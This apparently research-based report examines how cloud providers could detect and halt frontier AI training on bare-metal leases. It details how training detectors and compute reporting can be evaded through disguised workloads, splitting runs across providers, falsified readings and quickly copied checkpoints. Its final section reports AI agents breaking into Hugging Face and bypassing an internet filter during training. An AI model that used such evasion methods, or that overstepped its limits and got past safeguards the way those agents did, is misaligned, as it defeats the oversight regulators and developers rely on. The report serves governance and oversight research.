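Ordinary encryption hides the content of what a customer sends or stores, but not its volume or timing. If the customer routes its internet traffic through a private tunnel, the provider also can't see the traffic's final destination. If the customer holds the keys to its stored data, the provider can see how large a checkpoint is but can't read its contents. Neither step affects the provider's billing records or electricity readings.

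Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use through a trusted execution environment, a mode in which the hardware keeps code and data secret from anyone the customer has not authorised. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that NVIDIA's H100 and data-centre processors from Intel and AMD already had this feature, and that providers were increasingly offering it.

On a virtual machine, confidential computing mainly blocks the view from the hypervisor. A bare-metal provider has no hypervisor, so it loses less. It would still lose a possible fallback, using its control of the hardware to inspect the customer's memory. Training repeatedly changes the model's weights in memory and inference does not, so a provider that could watch those changes would have very strong evidence of training. Heim and colleagues considered this method impossible at the time, and confidential computing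 would block any version of it that worked without the customer's cooperation.

Confidential computing can also limit what monitoring software reports, even when no one has tampered with it. Detailed performance counters can leak information about the computation they measure, so designers of a confidential computing mode have reason to restrict them. The provider would still see the lease, the power draw and the amount of traffic between servers.

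Some providers will want to see less, because their customers value secrecy. Heim and colleagues say that confidential computing could prevent governments from forcing providers to hand over sensitive data. This appeals to foreign customers in particular. The same hardware might one day let a customer prove selected facts about a job without revealing the rest, but nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

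### When a developer leases from several providers

No single provider can see a developer's total compute use once the developer has a second provider. Heim and colleagues mention Anthropic's ties to both Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI has had large commitments with CoreWeave as well as its partnership with Microsoft. Each provider has only its own invoices. The providers are competitors, and sharing details of a customer's training runs could breach confidentiality or raise antitrust problems.

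Even if providers shared their invoices, adding them up would not be simple. IREN leases GPUs to Microsoft, so its records list Microsoft and not whichever developer may be using the machines. If both companies reported those GPUs, a regulator could count them twice. In the United States, nobody has to report them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observed in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

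A developer could exploit this by dividing a run so that every part stays below a threshold. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report. If the earlier run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations were spread over four providers, each leasing out 25,000 H100s for 90 days, a provider that assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 7.7 × 10^25 operations and see nothing to report. A provider that used the theoretical ceiling instead would get 1.9 × 10^26 and flag the lease. A rule based on lease data would therefore have to specify the utilisation that providers assume.

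Heim and colleagues doubted that structuring would be practical. They reasoned that each new generation of models needs about ten times the computing of the last, so if lawmakers set the threshold just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. That holds for a model of 10^27 operations, but a model that exceeds the threshold by less needs far fewer providers, as the four-provider example shows.

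Training across distant sites is also getting easier. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that algorithms that need less communication between clusters increase the risk of structuring and make training harder to detect and shut down. They distinguish distributed training, which one developer runs across several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses computers contributed by a community. A developer with several bare-metal leases would be doing distributed training.

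Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers, record basic measurements for each workload, and report large workloads to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

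In Seferis and Fist's method, each provider first checks every workload against three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. It counts as potentially training if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24, so that providers still notice small pieces of a larger run.

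The next stage needs reports from all the providers. For each customer, the central body adds up flagged workloads that run one after another, and those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. It then checks combinations of the two. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years, the customer is due for inspection.

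The speed test can catch many split runs because a developer can't make the pieces small and also finish quickly. In the example with four providers, each lease runs at a pace that would reach 10^26 operations in about 117 days, so the test would flag each one on its own. The test also flags many other customers, because doing 10^26 operations in three to four years takes only about 2,000 to 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. A customer with that many chips may have no interest in frontier models.

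For pieces that run in parallel, the method depends on the data sent between them. In standard training, copies of a model exchange an amount of data roughly equal to the model's size after every step. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication by a factor of about 500, but those experiments used only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. They expect the remaining traffic to be easy to notice in frontier training. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would still send about two terabytes per exchange, at regular intervals. They concede that the method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end.

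They also argue that a developer can disguise a training run by adding fake work, but can't remove the operations and bandwidth the run needs. This is true of the computation itself, but it is true of the provider's measurements only where the customer can't falsify them. A bare-metal customer can falsify any measurement that comes from its own operating system.

Rahman and Tajdari say that the defence against structuring fails if tenants can disguise training from the provider that hosts them. They assume a cloud tenant who doesn't control the host's operating system, but a bare-metal customer does control it. That makes the customer more like the other adversary they consider, an operator that owns its hardware and runs all the software. Against that adversary, they assume special hardware that stops anyone from disabling the GPU's counters or feeding false readings to the monitor.

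Bare metal also leaves the provider without separate workloads to count, which Seferis and Fist's method requires. The method assumes that customers submit workloads one at a time and state the hardware each one needs. A bare-metal customer states its hardware needs only once, when it signs the lease. A provider could treat the whole lease as one workload, but then nearly every large lease with a fast fabric would count as training, even if the customer only ran inference. Regulators would get a list of developers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, most of whom they could probably name already. To narrow the list, each provider would have to tell training from inference within a lease, using only measurements that the customer can't rewrite.

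## Can measurements show that a leased cluster is training a model?

Outside measurements can probably show that a large cluster is training a model, because a training run repeats the same short cycle for weeks. Researchers tested this in 2026 on single GPUs, on servers of up to eight GPUs and on simulated data centres, but not yet on a real cluster of thousands of GPUs. A provider with a bare-metal customer also has to ask who controls the instrument, and whether detecting training would tell a regulator what it needs to know.

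### The power cycle of a training run

In each training step, every GPU runs the model forwards on its share of a batch of data to make predictions, then backwards to work out how each weight should change. The GPUs then exchange these changes before starting the next step. Computing draws more power than the exchange, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second. It relies on published figures in which computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

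Inference on a busy service has no such common rhythm. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the batch keeps changing and the power fluctuates across a wide range of frequencies. On a graph of signal strength against frequency, training appears as a narrow line near one cycle per second, and inference as a broad, low band. The training line also drifts, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest, and one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours.

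This cycle is hard to see on a single GPU, which has no other GPU to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed the draw by only a few watts. But a single GPU still has to update the model's weights at the end of each step. The update draws less power than the rest of the step because its speed depends mainly on memory, and inference has no similar phase. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update was the most recognisable part of training.

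Training on a passage also takes more energy than running the model over it. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that it takes three times as much, because training adds a backward pass that needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass. This is of limited help to a provider, because the provider doesn't know how much text the customer is processing.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is no better as a simple test. When Rahman and Tajdari tried it on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training. A detector has to follow how the readings change over time.

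### Detection when nobody is hiding

Rahman and Tajdari made the broadest set of recordings, covering 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. 867 runs were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Earlier research, including a 2022 challenge based on the MIT Supercloud, had separated machine learning from other computing when users weren't disguising their work. Their recordings include 421 disguised training runs.

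The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It used 166 features calculated from the nine readings in each 30-second window, such as average power and how regularly it repeated. It classified 98.2% of the work correctly and misclassified 3.06% of the non-training work as training. When trained on data from eight GPU models, it was over 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth.

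An error rate of 3% still produces many false alarms on a large lease. If 4,000 servers of eight GPUs each ran only inference, the detector would wrongly label almost 1,000 GPUs as training at any moment. A provider would have to look for groups of GPUs that kept the label for hours.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the GPU's software, using a current probe clamped around the power cable of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 non-AI programs. Their random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They sampled the current about ten million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they cut the rate by a factor of 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

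Their inference recordings cover only prefill, in which a model reads a prompt, and not decoding, in which it writes the answer. Even on prefill, the detector did not transfer well to new recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two published versions of it on his own recordings from an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one hidden training run completely. Kimpson's instrument sampled at a different rate and filtered the signal differently, so the comparison is not clean, but a provider would need to test any such detector on its own machines before relying on it.

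Putting one meter on a hall would be much easier than putting a probe on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated one. In their simulation, one large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90% of the peak power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs account for the rest.

To follow the drifting training line, they borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

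score = average over all frames of [ln(power on the path ÷ median power in the frame) − frequency steps moved since the last frame]

Each frequency step is 1/16 of a cycle per second. Subtracting the steps from the score keeps a path from scoring high by jumping between random peaks. A training run scores well because the path can bend to follow its line, while inference has no strong line to follow.

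Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1% of simulated periods without the large training job would trigger it. The method then detected 96% to 100% of the five-minute training periods, depending on how far the frequency drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of the simulation on published measurements, but they designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. This is a serious weakness because the false-alarm rate depends on what inference looks like. They acknowledge that bulk inference jobs, or servers that only process prompts, might also have a regular cycle. Even if the simulation is right, a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period means about three false alarms per meter per day.

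None of these experiments includes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Much of that work is inference, so a detector that performs well on conventional training could do worse on a cluster that alternates between generating answers and updating weights.

### Which instruments the customer can reach

A bare-metal customer could falsify the GPU readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would fix this. The 98.2% figure therefore indicates what a provider could do if it ran the operating system or if the customer cooperated. Otherwise, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need protected counters, signed readings, and a way to verify the monitoring program.

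A provider can still get two of the nine readings, power and temperature, from the management controller. None of these studies tested a classifier on controller readings alone. The data-centre simulation by Kimpson and colleagues suggests that the meter should take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with one-second averages, which each covered roughly a whole training cycle and so smoothed out its variation.

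A controller or billing meter that reports once a second or less often could therefore miss the cycle even if it measures the cluster's energy use correctly. One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari, but they also had readings of memory and GPU utilisation.

Electrical current probes and power meters don't rely on the customer's software. The provider of a bare-metal lease is also in a better position than the hypothetical inspector in these studies, who faces an operator in control of the whole building. That operator could flatten the measured load by placing a large energy store between the GPUs and the meter, which a bare-metal customer normally can't do because the provider owns the power equipment.

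The provider might have installed energy storage itself, since the power swings of training cause problems for the electricity grid. It would then have to put the meter between the storage and the GPUs. In colocation, or in a developer's own data centre, the party under inspection may control some of this equipment, which weakens the inspector's position.

The method with the stronger evidence is the less practical one for a provider. Gargiulo and Kulp used real measurements, but their method would need 100,000 probes for a lease of 100,000 GPUs, and someone would have to fit them inside the servers. A few meters on the racks or the hall would be far cheaper, but the evidence for those comes from simulations. The obvious next step would be a trial on a real cluster, which a provider that owns both the servers and the power supply could run without access to the customer's software.

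### What it costs to hide

All three detectors lose accuracy when someone disguises the training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the detector after each round. The detector averaged 95.2% on families it had not yet learned from, or 92.2% when these included attackers who had studied an earlier version of it. Against those attackers alone, it scored between 43% and 87%. It detected every disguise once it had learned from examples of it.

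The score of 43% was for a light form of fine-tuning, which changes few of a model's weights. The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs at once. That is encouraging for detecting very large runs, but the servers had no more than eight GPUs, and Rahman and Tajdari didn't test attackers who rewrote the low-level code that runs on the GPU.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, each unfamiliar to the detector. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them and between 48 and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked specifically for the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%. (They compare their results with an average of 98.2% on unfamiliar disguises in the earlier study, but Rahman and Tajdari's average for those was 92.2%.)

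In the data-centre simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises at a total of 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute periods at 43 of those settings, but the best disguise hid 73% of the periods. A real run lasts for weeks, so they also combined evidence from successive periods in a test designed to raise false alarms on 0.1% of innocent runs. This test caught 44% of the best-concealed runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

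Running the test longer would catch few of the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would miss those runs however long it ran.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a run that would otherwise take 90 days would take between 125 and 293 days on the same hardware.

The best disguise in the simulation did not slow the hardware, but it made the model learn less from each unit of computing. In a small real experiment, Kimpson and colleagues found that this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings. At 93%, the 90-day run would take about 174 days. A second disguise required 267% more computing, and within six hours the test still caught every run that used it. These figures come from a model with 30 million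 parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, so they could be quite different at the scale regulators care about.

On a rented cluster, a developer that needed nearly twice as many GPUs to hide a run from the power meter would also have to sign a much larger lease, and the provider has better records of the lease than of anything else. Some disguises also increase power use outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari found that on a desktop machine, everything apart from the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under several disguises, because the CPU was working hard. A meter at the wall measured this extra power, but the GPU's own readings did not include it.

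### Checking the work against a declaration

A provider could also record measurements of permitted work and flag anything that differs. Kimpson tested this on one H200 running a model of 168 million parameters, using 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings. He built the detector from recordings of an idle GPU, prefill and decoding, with no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. On the test day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes.

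The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU spent less than half an hour decoding and no time on prefill. The detector raised no alarms during decoding, but with so little data the true rate there could be as high as 6.3 an hour, even on one GPU.

The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson used a short reference from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work recorded on other days. If the reference leaves out a permitted job, the detector can stay in alarm almost the whole time that job runs, which makes the problem obvious. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it can make the detector miss hidden training without raising extra alarms. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and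 regularly test the detector on known training.

A bare-metal customer controls the machines during those recordings and has no duty to tell the provider what it runs. The provider would need an agreement that let it supervise the recordings and repeat them whenever the customer changed its software. A customer that leased a cluster only to serve a few stable models might accept this. A laboratory that tests new training code every week probably would not, and it would have to declare training anyway.

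An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the GPU has done something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when he ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates and so could not have improved a model.

### Detecting training and checking a rule

A frontier laboratory does not hide that it trains models. It may have leased the cluster for that purpose and said so publicly. The provider would then learn nothing new from even a perfect training detector, and the laboratory would have no reason to disguise the workload.

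| Rule | What detecting training would settle | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this cluster | Most of the question | An explanation for each alarm |
| Report any run above 10^26 operations | Only that some training took place | Which GPUs worked on which model, and for how long |
| Stop training one particular model | Only whether all training had stopped | The identity of any model still in training |
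| Test a model for safety before release | Nothing | The test results and access to the model |

Detection would be more useful when the provider doesn't know what a customer is using the cluster for. In Seferis and Fist's scheme for finding split runs, nearly every large bare-metal lease would count as training. A reliable detector could rule out the leases used only for inference, and the regulator could then question the remaining customers. It could also detect training on a cluster that a customer had leased only for inference.

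For a laboratory that trains openly, the provider would have to tell one run from another. The frequency of the power cycle might help, since it depends on model size, batch size and how the work is divided among the GPUs. With a meter on each rack, a provider could look for racks with the same frequency and estimate how many GPUs were working together. These studies did not test this method. Kimpson and colleagues expect training runs to fall between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, a range that covers only 16 of their detector's frequency steps, so two separate runs could easily fall in the same step.

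They also accept that where some training is permitted, their detector would find it but not show which run it belonged to or how large that run was. To gauge a run's size, they suggest using total energy use, which they examined in another study. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much undeclared computing a machine could do without its power meter revealing it. This is difficult to determine because operations use different amounts of energy. On an A100, the most energy-intensive operations they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of the number format.

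Their worst case shows how large the uncertainty can be, even when the inspector knows the number format of the declared work. Suppose that work takes up 42% of an A100's 16-bit capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second. At the measured costs of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, it could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts. The GPU's background power is uncertain by another 41 watts. Together, that leaves up to 184 watts that the inspector can't attribute. The cheapest operations in the experiments cost about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could pay for another 361 trillion operations per second:

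184 watts ÷ 0.51 picojoules per operation ≈ 361 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.16 × the GPU's 16-bit capacity

The result can exceed the GPU's 16-bit capacity because the cheapest operations use an 8-bit format, which an A100 processes twice as fast.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most helpful to a cheat at the same time, and the operations that used the least energy in the experiment only multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. In a test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity. That is still far too much for a meter reading to establish whether a run passed a legal threshold. They have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre, and they did not vary the GPU's clock speed, which could increase the uncertainty.

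An inspector could narrow the range by repeating the declared work on trusted hardware and measuring its energy use. If the inspector also knows the original GPU's clock speed, the upper limit falls to about 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work is also limited to the two measured AI workloads, and to 0.059 if the GPU's background power is uncertain by 31 watts instead of 41. But no inspector can yet verify the clock speed from outside, and repeating the work would require the customer's code and data. Many customers lease bare metal to keep their code and data private.

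## What can the provider stop, and what would hold it back?

Suppose a provider learns, from its own measurements or from a regulator, that a bare-metal customer is training a model that breaks a rule. The provider owns the servers, the network and usually the power equipment, so it can shut down the whole lease within minutes. Stopping only the offending run is much harder without the customer's help. The provider may also have promised not to interfere, and interfering could cost it a lot of money.

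### The switches a provider keeps

The table lists the main ways to cut off a bare-metal customer. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that the provider has already automated each step.

| Means | Speed | What it stops | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the account | Seconds | New orders and access to provider-run storage | Little; running jobs continue |
| Blocking external traffic | Seconds to minutes | Public services, remote logins and copying data out | Everyone who uses the customer's services on that cluster |
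| Isolating servers on the fabric | Minutes | Any job that spans several servers | All such jobs on the isolated servers |
| Switching servers off through the management controller | Seconds for one, minutes for thousands | Everything on the chosen servers | Unsaved work on those servers |
| Cutting the power | Seconds, or longer if a technician has to do it by hand | Everything on the circuit | Switches, storage and perhaps other customers' machines |

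On a managed service, closing the account can be enough to stop a customer's jobs, because the provider's software runs them and can end them. On bare metal, the customer's operating system keeps running without the provider's approval, so a training job would continue until it needed something from the provider, such as files in provider-run storage.

If the provider blocks external traffic, users lose access to any model that the customer serves from the cluster. The customer's engineers can't log in either, unless they have a private line into the building. Training may continue without them, and scripts can restart it after many of its frequent hardware failures, but eventually a failure would probably need a person to fix it.

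The provider can stop a large training run more directly by isolating the servers on the fabric. On InfiniBand, it can do this by changing the partition keys. The GPUs then wait for updates that never arrive, and the job hangs or crashes. Work that fits on one server or inside one GB200 rack can continue.

The provider can send the operating system a shutdown request through the management controller, but a bare-metal customer can set its system to ignore it. The provider can also force the power off, which the operating system can't prevent. A forced shutdown loses whatever is in memory but normally leaves the data on the disks. A provider switching off thousands of servers would probably do it in batches, because suddenly removing such a large load can disturb the electricity supply.

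Cutting power at the rack or the hall works even if the customer controls the management controllers, so a colocation landlord can do it too. Recovery can be slow because technicians might have to repeat some of the work of bringing up a new rack.

### Stopping one run among many

In the earlier example, a developer leases 4,000 bare-metal servers and uses 2,000 of them to train one model. The other 2,000 run experiments and answer users' requests. Suppose a regulator orders the provider to stop the training run and leave everything else alone.

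The provider has no job list, but its fabric counters might reveal a group of about 2,000 servers that exchange data with one another. If the provider forces those servers off, the customer's scheduler detects that they are missing and requeues the training job. If the job has top priority, the scheduler stops the experiments and inference on the remaining 2,000 servers, which the regulator wanted to leave alone, and starts the job there. The run that the regulator wanted to stop could be going again within the hour.

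Switching off a single server would interrupt the whole run only briefly, because the customer's scheduler would bring in a spare. To be sure of stopping the run, the provider would have to switch off all 4,000 servers.

In principle, the provider could take the less drastic step of splitting the fabric into 250 groups of 16 servers. Much of the inference could continue within a group, but a 2,000-server training run could not. This would still stop every large job on the lease, whichever model it was for. The provider would also have to limit the servers' slower, ordinary network connections, because a developer might otherwise use them for training methods that need little communication.

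None of these measures destroys the model. The developer loses only the work since its last checkpoint, which is at most one hour of a 720-hour run if it saves hourly. The developer can then resume training on any suitable cluster that has a copy of the checkpoint.

Making that copy doesn't take long. In a common training set-up, a full checkpoint needs about 14 bytes for each parameter: two for the weight itself, and 12 for a more precise copy and the running averages that the training method uses. For a model with a trillion parameters and a line that carries 100 gigabits per second, the time is:

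10^12 parameters × 14 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 1,120 seconds ≈ 19 minutes

To keep the checkpoint on the cluster, a provider would therefore have to block external traffic before doing anything the customer could notice. Even then, a careful developer may already have copies elsewhere.

If the provider stopped the 30-day run on day 20, the developer could finish it in ten days on another cluster of the same size, or in about 20 days on one half as large. Renting such a cluster at short notice could be difficult. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported a capacity shortage at one large provider in August. But a developer with leases from several providers could pause less important work at another provider and move the run there. A shutdown by one provider would delay such a developer, so a regulator that wanted to stop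 the model for good would need all the providers to refuse it.

### What the contracts allow

Two of CoreWeave's large contracts are public because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with some commercial details blacked out. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers a "Bare Metal Environment", so at least part of OpenAI's capacity under it is bare metal. According to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an unsigned collection of extracts, OpenAI committed up to $6.5 billion under this agreement.

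Under the bare-metal agreement, CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service "at any time for any reason", with a few exceptions. It may suspend the service to obey a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. The other exceptions are agreed outages, unpaid bills, a request from OpenAI, and force majeure (events outside CoreWeave's control).

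A regulator with authority over AI developers but not over cloud companies might not be able to use this list. CoreWeave could argue that the regulator's demand was force majeure, since the definition includes government actions, but only if the company couldn't reasonably get around the demand.

CoreWeave must notify OpenAI as soon as it knows of a cause for suspension, unless the law forbids the notice. If the cause is a court order, CoreWeave must cooperate with reasonable requests to help OpenAI challenge the order. The suspension must be as short as possible. These are reasonable terms for a customer that pays billions, but early notice would also give a developer time to copy its checkpoints. A regulator that wanted to prevent the copying would need the legal power to forbid the notice.

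CoreWeave also gave up the right to end the contract over misuse. If OpenAI uses the servers unlawfully or breaks CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of claims that others bring against CoreWeave. CoreWeave can terminate for other serious breaches, such as non-payment, after a notice period whose length it blacked out. Even then, it usually has to keep the service running for a transition period and give at least two weeks' notice of the final date.

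The exceptions do not include a security emergency. If CoreWeave saw a leased cluster attacking another company's computers, it would apparently have to wait for a legal order or a suspension request from OpenAI.

The agreement also restricts monitoring. CoreWeave may not access the data in OpenAI's environment except where the law requires it, and it has no right to examine that data for legal compliance. It may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation, and these must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. CoreWeave can meter its power supply to run the building, but using the readings to work out what OpenAI was training could well breach the agreement. No unredacted clause in the main agreement lets CoreWeave audit OpenAI's workloads.

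CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers cloud services in general and leaves CoreWeave much freer to act.

| Term | OpenAI, bare metal | Meta, general cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Only for the listed causes | At CoreWeave's "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, the security of its systems or a government demand |
| Breach of the acceptable-use policy | Indemnity only | Breach of contract, which can lead to termination if it is serious and Meta does not correct it |
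| Access to customer data | Only where the law requires it | Where the law requires it or the service needs it |
| Usage statistics | Only about CoreWeave's own performance | CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use, but the statistics must not identify Meta |
| After CoreWeave terminates | Service continues for a transition period | CoreWeave may re-let the reserved servers if Meta has not corrected the breach in time |

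Meta is also a very large customer, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have negotiated harder, or CoreWeave may accept tighter limits when it supplies only the hardware, but two contracts are too few to tell.

Unplanned interruptions can cost CoreWeave money too. It promises each customer a level of availability, and its first-quarter report lists credits under these promises among the things that could reduce its future revenue (CoreWeave, 2026). In the OpenAI agreement, every interruption counts against the availability target except planned maintenance and force majeure. CoreWeave must normally give OpenAI at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance, or 24 hours if the work is critical, so it couldn't easily claim that a sudden shutdown was maintenance.

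Customers on standard terms have much less protection. CoreWeave reserves the right in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) to take "remedial action" against any use that it decides is in breach, and its *Terms of Service* make that policy part of the contract. Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company, warns in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) that it may suspend or terminate a service after one serious violation. Google (2025) has a general ban on illegal activity on its cloud, which would presumably cover a training run that broke a licensing law.

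Providers therefore have the widest powers over customers who sign the standard contract, few of whom are likely to be training frontier models. A laboratory that commits billions of dollars can negotiate these powers away, as OpenAI did.

### What a shutdown would cost the provider

CoreWeave's accounts illustrate the financial pressure on a provider with a few very large customers. Microsoft accounted for 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to the annual report quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave received 45% of its revenue from its largest customer, down from 72% a year earlier, and 20% from the next largest, but did not name either. Committed contracts brought in 98% of its revenue, and it had $98.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

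By the third quarter, CoreWeave (2026) had revenue of $3.66 billion and an operating income of $207 million. If one customer still provided 45% of the revenue, its daily fees would be:

$3.66 billion × 45% ÷ 92 days ≈ $17.9 million

If CoreWeave suspended that customer for 12 days, lost the fees and saved nothing on its costs, it would lose the equivalent of the quarter's operating income. It has little room for such a loss, since it paid $846 million in net interest that quarter, about four times its operating income. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) put its debt near $47 billion.

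The provider loses these fees only if it stops the work itself. CoreWeave's committed contracts are typically "take-or-pay", so the customer pays for the machines even if it pauses its own training. Under the OpenAI agreement, however, OpenAI owes nothing for service that CoreWeave suspends, unless the suspension follows an official order or demand that resulted solely from OpenAI's breach of contract. CoreWeave would therefore be much better off if it could persuade OpenAI to pause voluntarily.

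The lenders also have an interest in keeping the customer connected. CoreWeave borrows much of its money through subsidiaries that hold GPUs and customer contracts, and the lenders have a claim on the subsidiaries' assets. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* presents this as a new way to finance data centres, with spending tied "directly to long-term contracted demand". In early 2026, the company arranged an $8.5 billion loan facility that is non-recourse, which generally means the lenders can claim the borrower's assets but not the parent company's. If a suspension stopped a customer's payments, the subsidiary might struggle to repay its loans.

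CoreWeave could reduce the loss by finding another customer. Gulf News reported that its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in November 2026 that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers. CoreWeave also said that rental prices for older NVIDIA chips had risen by 30% to 50% in a quarter. Intrator has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but if he is right, CoreWeave would lose much less than the departing customer's share of its revenue.

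New buyers would help only if CoreWeave ended the contract, because during a temporary suspension the idle servers are still reserved for the customer. Under the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave would also have to wait for the transition period to end before re-letting the servers. A provider with more customers and less debt could absorb the loss more easily, so CoreWeave's figures don't represent the whole industry.

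Reputation, liability and legal orders give a provider reasons to stop a dangerous training run. It would not want the public to learn that it had knowingly hosted one. CoreWeave also has reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. In the third quarter of 2026, it announced a collaboration with the contractor Leidos on defence and intelligence work, and a contract to supply a cloud for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading developers of foundation models use its cloud, and those customers would notice if it cut one of them off on suspicion alone.

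Liability would be a stronger motive if the contract did not shift so much of it to the customer. OpenAI's indemnity for unlawful use is exempt from the agreement's cap on damages, so it protects CoreWeave even against very large claims. But the indemnity is worth only as much as OpenAI can pay, and it wouldn't protect CoreWeave's executives from prosecution if they had knowingly helped to break the law.

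A legal order is the strongest reason for a provider to suspend a customer because it removes the contractual obstacle and, if it applies to every provider, the competitive one. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which must turn away some passengers, and with banks, which must act against illicit money. An airline that obeys such a rule loses few customers to rivals, because they must obey it too. Under the terms OpenAI negotiated, CoreWeave would probably comply with a clear order to suspend service, but it has no right to act on its own suspicions and little incentive to do so.

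### Who stopped training in 2026

The laboratories themselves announced the training pauses of 2026. In July, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

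In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop by model or type of work. A developer that runs its own scheduler can do this by cancelling those jobs. A bare-metal provider could not have selected this way and would have had to shut down whole clusters, including any public services running on them.

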